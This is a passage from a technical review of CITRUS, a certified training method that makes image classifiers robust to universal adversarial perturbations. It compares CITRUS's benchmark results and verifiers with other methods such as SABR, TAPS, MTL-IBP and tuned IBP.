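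CITRUS fits the pattern only when τ = ε. In that case, step 1 can only return v_j = 0, so every box is the full region around x_i. The loss for each image is then n − 1 identical copies of the ordinary IBP loss, and the other images' attacks have no effect. When τ = 0, CITRUS becomes adversarial training on other images' attacks, and its loss can be well below the lower bound that an attack on x_i itself would give. The success of the per-input methods is therefore encouraging for CITRUS, but determining whether its own approximation is good requires an experiment with a verifier.

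*Certification* here means bounding how much any shared u within ε can reduce accuracy. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* does this by keeping u as a variable, and its verifier uses neither the v_j nor τ. For each image and each wrong class, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's lead, in the form a·u + b. An optimiser then searches for the u that leaves the fewest images with a positive bound against every wrong class. For A, B and C, the bounds could be 0.5 − u, 0.8 − u and u + 0.6. At u = 0.9 only C's bound is positive, and no other u leaves fewer positive, so the verifier certifies an accuracy of one third. Per-input certification gives zero.

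The optimiser has to make yes-or-no choices about which images stay certified (50 for five images and ten classes), and these choices provide little useful gradient for training. The method is therefore awkward as a training loss but suitable for checking a network after training. Xu and Singh evaluate their networks with RACoon, a more precise verifier that Singh developed with Debangshu Banerjee. As with SABR, boxes that miss an important perturbation during training can lower the certified accuracy but cannot invalidate it.

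## What CITRUS gained and lost in benchmarks

Xu and Singh tested CITRUS on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They report each network's standard accuracy and its certified UAP accuracy, a proved lower bound on accuracy when the same universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is added to every image. Tracking one perturbation through 10,000 images at once is infeasible, so they split the test set into groups of five images.

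### One perturbation on five images

For each set, the verifier computes how many of the five images are guaranteed to keep their correct label, whichever single perturbation within ε the attacker applies to all five. The certified UAP accuracy is the average over all sets.

Suppose a test set of ten images is split into two sets of five, and the verifier proves that no single perturbation can make the network mislabel more than two images in the first set or more than one in the second. The guaranteed accuracies are then 60% and 80%, which average 70%. A perturbation applied to all ten images can cause at most three mistakes, so accuracy on the whole test set must also be at least 70%. The worst-case accuracy may be higher, since the perturbation that causes the most mistakes in one set may cause none in the other.

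With only one image per set, the result is per-input certified accuracy, which is therefore a lower bound on a network's accuracy under any universal attack. Larger sets can give tighter bounds but are harder to verify. With sets of five images, verifying one network took about 8 hours on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on TinyImageNet.

The bound also depends on how well the verifier uses the shared perturbation. The verifier from Zeng, Shi and colleagues' *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* links the five images only at the input, where the same u enters every bound. RACoon, from Banerjee and Singh's *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), links them at every layer. Verifiers of this kind replace each ReLU with straight-line bounds, and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(x). RACoon chooses these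 slopes for all the images together, so that the bounds rule out as many shared perturbations as possible. In Banerjee and Singh's experiments, Zeng and colleagues' verifier improved only to a limited extent on treating the images independently, and RACoon was significantly more precise.

Xu and Singh name RACoon as their verifier in some places and a modified version of Zeng and colleagues' verifier in others, which may be two descriptions of the same program. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) adds case splitting to RACoon's joint bounds and reports substantial gains in precision on a wide range of networks, including some trained with CITRUS. The scores below may therefore be too low, and by different amounts for different training methods.

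Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, argue that splitting on the difference between two runs at the same ReLU is more useful than splitting on the value entering a ReLU in one run, as RABBit does. They tested this on global robustness, the requirement that similar inputs anywhere give similar outputs, so it is unclear whether the change would also tighten bounds for universal perturbations.

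### Scores in the five settings

The benchmarks compare CITRUS with IBP, SABR and TAPS. TAPS is a per-input method that uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. All scores are percentages.

| Setting | CITRUS, standard / certified UAP | Best rival, standard | Best rival, certified UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.27 / 98.41 | 99.23 (SABR) | 98.65 (TAPS) |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.04 / 95.61 | 98.75 (SABR) | 95.37 (SABR) |
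| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 83.45 / 66.98 | 79.76 (TAPS) | 66.62 (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 63.12 / 39.88 | 52.82 (TAPS) | 41.57 (SABR) |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 35.62 / 26.27 | 28.98 (TAPS) | 24.71 (TAPS) |

Except at ε = 0.1, the networks labeled TAPS seem to be STAPS networks, because their standard accuracies match those Mao and colleagues list for STAPS in CTBENCH. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.

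CITRUS has the highest standard accuracy in all five settings and the highest certified UAP accuracy in three. Its leads in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, from 3.7 to 10.3 points, are too large to be chance. The differences in certified UAP accuracy are mostly tiny, and Xu and Singh report no repeat runs. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained per-input methods with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached half a point, and they disregard differences smaller than that. By this standard, CITRUS's certified UAP accuracy is higher than its competitors' on TinyImageNet, lower than the best of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and roughly level with the best elsewhere.

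The loss at 8/255 fits a pattern that Mao and colleagues found among per-input methods. The networks with the weakest regularisation had the highest certified accuracy at small ε, but the link between regularisation and certified accuracy was much less clear at large ε. They warn that weakening regularisation in the wrong way can lower certified accuracy.

Part of the benefit of assuming a weaker attacker requires no new training. SABR's published network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.13% against per-input perturbations and 41.57% against UAPs.

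Provable robustness still lowers accuracy a lot. An ordinarily trained network of the same design classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, according to Mao and colleagues. Accuracy with CITRUS is 8 points lower at 2/255 and 28 points lower at 8/255.

Universal adversarial training, which trains a network on a shared perturbation found by search, avoids this cost but gives almost no proof. Its class-wise version keeps a separate perturbation for each class. It reached 94.91% standard accuracy at 8/255, probably with a larger network, since this is higher than the figure for ordinary training. Its certified UAP accuracy was 1.51%, compared with 39.88% for CITRUS. (The introduction to the CITRUS paper misquotes the 39.88% as 35.62%.)

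An attacker may be unable to fool the network on some of the images outside the 1.51%. Mao and colleagues could not certify any of the ten images they tried on a network trained with PGD at 8/255, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, but the same network withstood a strong per-input attack on 35.93% of test images.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

CITRUS leaves out the box around each image's own attack. When Xu and Singh put these same-input boxes back, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified UAP accuracy rose by only 0.18 points, to 40.06%. SABR, which uses only same-input boxes, does slightly better than this hybrid on both measures. The gain in standard accuracy therefore depends on leaving those boxes out. The unusually small batches (five images, compared with the usual 128 in related methods) are unlikely to explain the gain, because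 the hybrid also used small batches and its standard accuracy was not high.

The experiment does not show how much the cross-input boxes contribute. Same-input boxes produce by far the highest losses, so removing them weakens regularisation, which alone would tend to raise standard accuracy. A useful control would be to reduce SABR's regularisation until it also reached 63% standard accuracy. If its certified UAP accuracy were then well below 39.88%, the difference would be due to the cross-input boxes. Xu and Singh do not report such a test.

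Singh and Xu varied the box radius τ from 0.3 to 0.9 times ε, and the batch size from 2 to 10. Increasing either tended to lower standard accuracy and raise certified UAP accuracy. With a batch size of 2, the network trains on each image with only one other image's attack, and certified UAP accuracy is low. It rises quickly as batches grow and then levels off.

CITRUS took 1,185 minutes to train at 8/255 on one graphics card, about five times as long as SABR, which took about 238. Xu and Singh give a factor of 4.21, which matches their 1,004 minutes for 2/255. Training on TinyImageNet took 3,583 minutes, or two and a half days. A batch of n images needs n(n − 1) boxes, but larger batches mean fewer batches, so the number of boxes per pass through the data is proportional to n − 1.

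### A rival left out of the comparison

The CITRUS paper does not include MTL-IBP, a per-input method from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, which appeared the year before. MTL-IBP computes the loss under a PGD attack and the IBP loss over the full box, and trains on a weighted average of the two:

loss = (1 − w) × attack loss + w × IBP loss

Mao and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP for CTBENCH, and on TinyImageNet it reached 35.97% standard accuracy and 27.73% per-input certified accuracy. Per-input certified accuracy is a lower bound on UAP accuracy, so this network beats CITRUS (35.62% and 26.27%) on both measures, although it was not trained against universal perturbations. The difference in standard accuracy is too small to be meaningful. The certified lead of 1.5 points would probably grow under a universal verifier, which added between 0.6 and 2.6 points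 for the other per-input networks on TinyImageNet. The original MTL-IBP network, with 37.56% and 26.09%, also had higher standard accuracy than CITRUS, and its certified accuracy was less than 0.2 points lower.

The argument does not carry over to CIFAR-10, where MTL-IBP's retuned scores are all lower than CITRUS's. Its standard accuracy is 78.82% at 2/255 and 54.28% at 8/255, which is 4.6 and 8.8 points below CITRUS's. Its other scores, 64.41% at 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255, are only lower bounds on its certified UAP accuracy. The true values could be higher than CITRUS's, so it is unknown which method does better on that measure.

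The two sets of results also come from different verifiers. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB, which splits problems into cases, while the CITRUS results come from RACoon, which does not. A verifier that combined case splitting with RACoon's method might raise CITRUS's TinyImageNet score.

### A better trade-off, or another point on it

Every method here has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so one pair of scores can't show whether a method is better or just tuned differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other setting gives a better score on one measure without a worse score on the other. They ran 300 training trials per method and benchmark for IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, a variant of IBP with tighter bounds. They did not test CITRUS or measure UAP accuracy.

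The table sets CITRUS beside networks from their fronts with high standard accuracy.

| Setting | Method | Standard | Per-input certified | Certified UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CITRUS | 63.12 | not reported | 39.88 |
| | IBP | 62.20 | 28.33 | not measured |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 | 28.72 | not measured |
| | SABR | 59.12 | 28.68 | not measured |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 | 32.55 | not measured |
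| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CITRUS | 83.45 | not reported | 66.98 |
| | SABR | 83.10 | 60.03 | not measured |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CITRUS | 35.62 | not reported | 26.27 |
| | SABR | 42.10 | 27.42 | not measured |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.75 | 30.67 | not measured |

On TinyImageNet, SABR and MTL-IBP beat CITRUS on both measures. The SABR network in the CITRUS comparison had a standard accuracy of 28.85%. Better tuning raised that accuracy by 13 percentage points, about twice CITRUS's lead over its best rival in that comparison.

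At 8/255, plain IBP comes within one percentage point of CITRUS's standard accuracy. The ordinary classification loss made up about three quarters of the total loss for the IBP network in the table until the end of training, whereas recent work had usually trained on the IBP loss alone. CITRUS's ten-point lead over competing published methods is therefore weak evidence that cross-input training is needed to reach 63% standard accuracy.

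At that accuracy, the IBP network's certified accuracy against universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) is at least 28.33%, which is 11.5 points below CITRUS's score, but it may be much higher. For the three rivals that Xu and Singh tested at 8/255, certified UAP accuracy exceeded the published per-input certified accuracy by 29% to 37% of the gap between that figure and standard accuracy. If the same held for the tuned IBP network, its certified UAP accuracy would be between 38% and 41%, a range that includes CITRUS's 39.88%.

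This extrapolation is crude, and at 2/255 the corresponding shares ranged from 15% to 47%. But the estimate makes it quite possible that CITRUS reaches another point on a trade-off that IBP already offers. Running RACoon on the tuned IBP network would settle the question for this setting.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CITRUS. Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as others in the field do, and their CIFAR-10 results were worse when they tuned on separate images. CITRUS might also improve with a proper hyperparameter search, since Xu and Singh took the ratio of τ to ε from SABR. That search would be slow, because SABR's search on TinyImageNet took 1,495 hours and CITRUS takes about five times as long to train.

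### Missing measurements

Xu and Singh report no attacks on the networks they trained with CITRUS. At 8/255, the certified UAP accuracy is 23 points below the standard accuracy. A strong universal attack would show how many of the images in that gap an attacker can make the network mislabel, and how many are safe even though the verifier can't certify them. For per-input methods, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very close. Mao and colleagues certified 35.34% of images on a SABR network at 8/255, and the network classified 36.11% correctly under attack.

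Singh and Xu also don't report CITRUS's per-input certified accuracy, which would show how much protection remains if the attacker can see each image. That figure also matters for the distorted perturbations that RobustUAP produces, though a certificate covers them only while they stay within ε. Rotating a perturbation mostly moves its pixel changes around, but raising its contrast by 20% can push it past ε.

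A certificate for five images assumes that all five receive the same perturbation. If a sticker on a lens changes contrast from one frame to the next, the frames receive different perturbations, and only per-input certificates cover that case.

Independent evidence on CITRUS is scarce, since neither CTBENCH nor the Pareto-front study includes it. Singh and Xu have also applied certified training to variational autoencoders, in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). These networks encode an input as a probability distribution and decode samples from it. FIRE, the wireless system that Liu and colleagues attacked with universal perturbations, is built on one. The new method uses the per-input threat model, bounding the worst case around each input separately.
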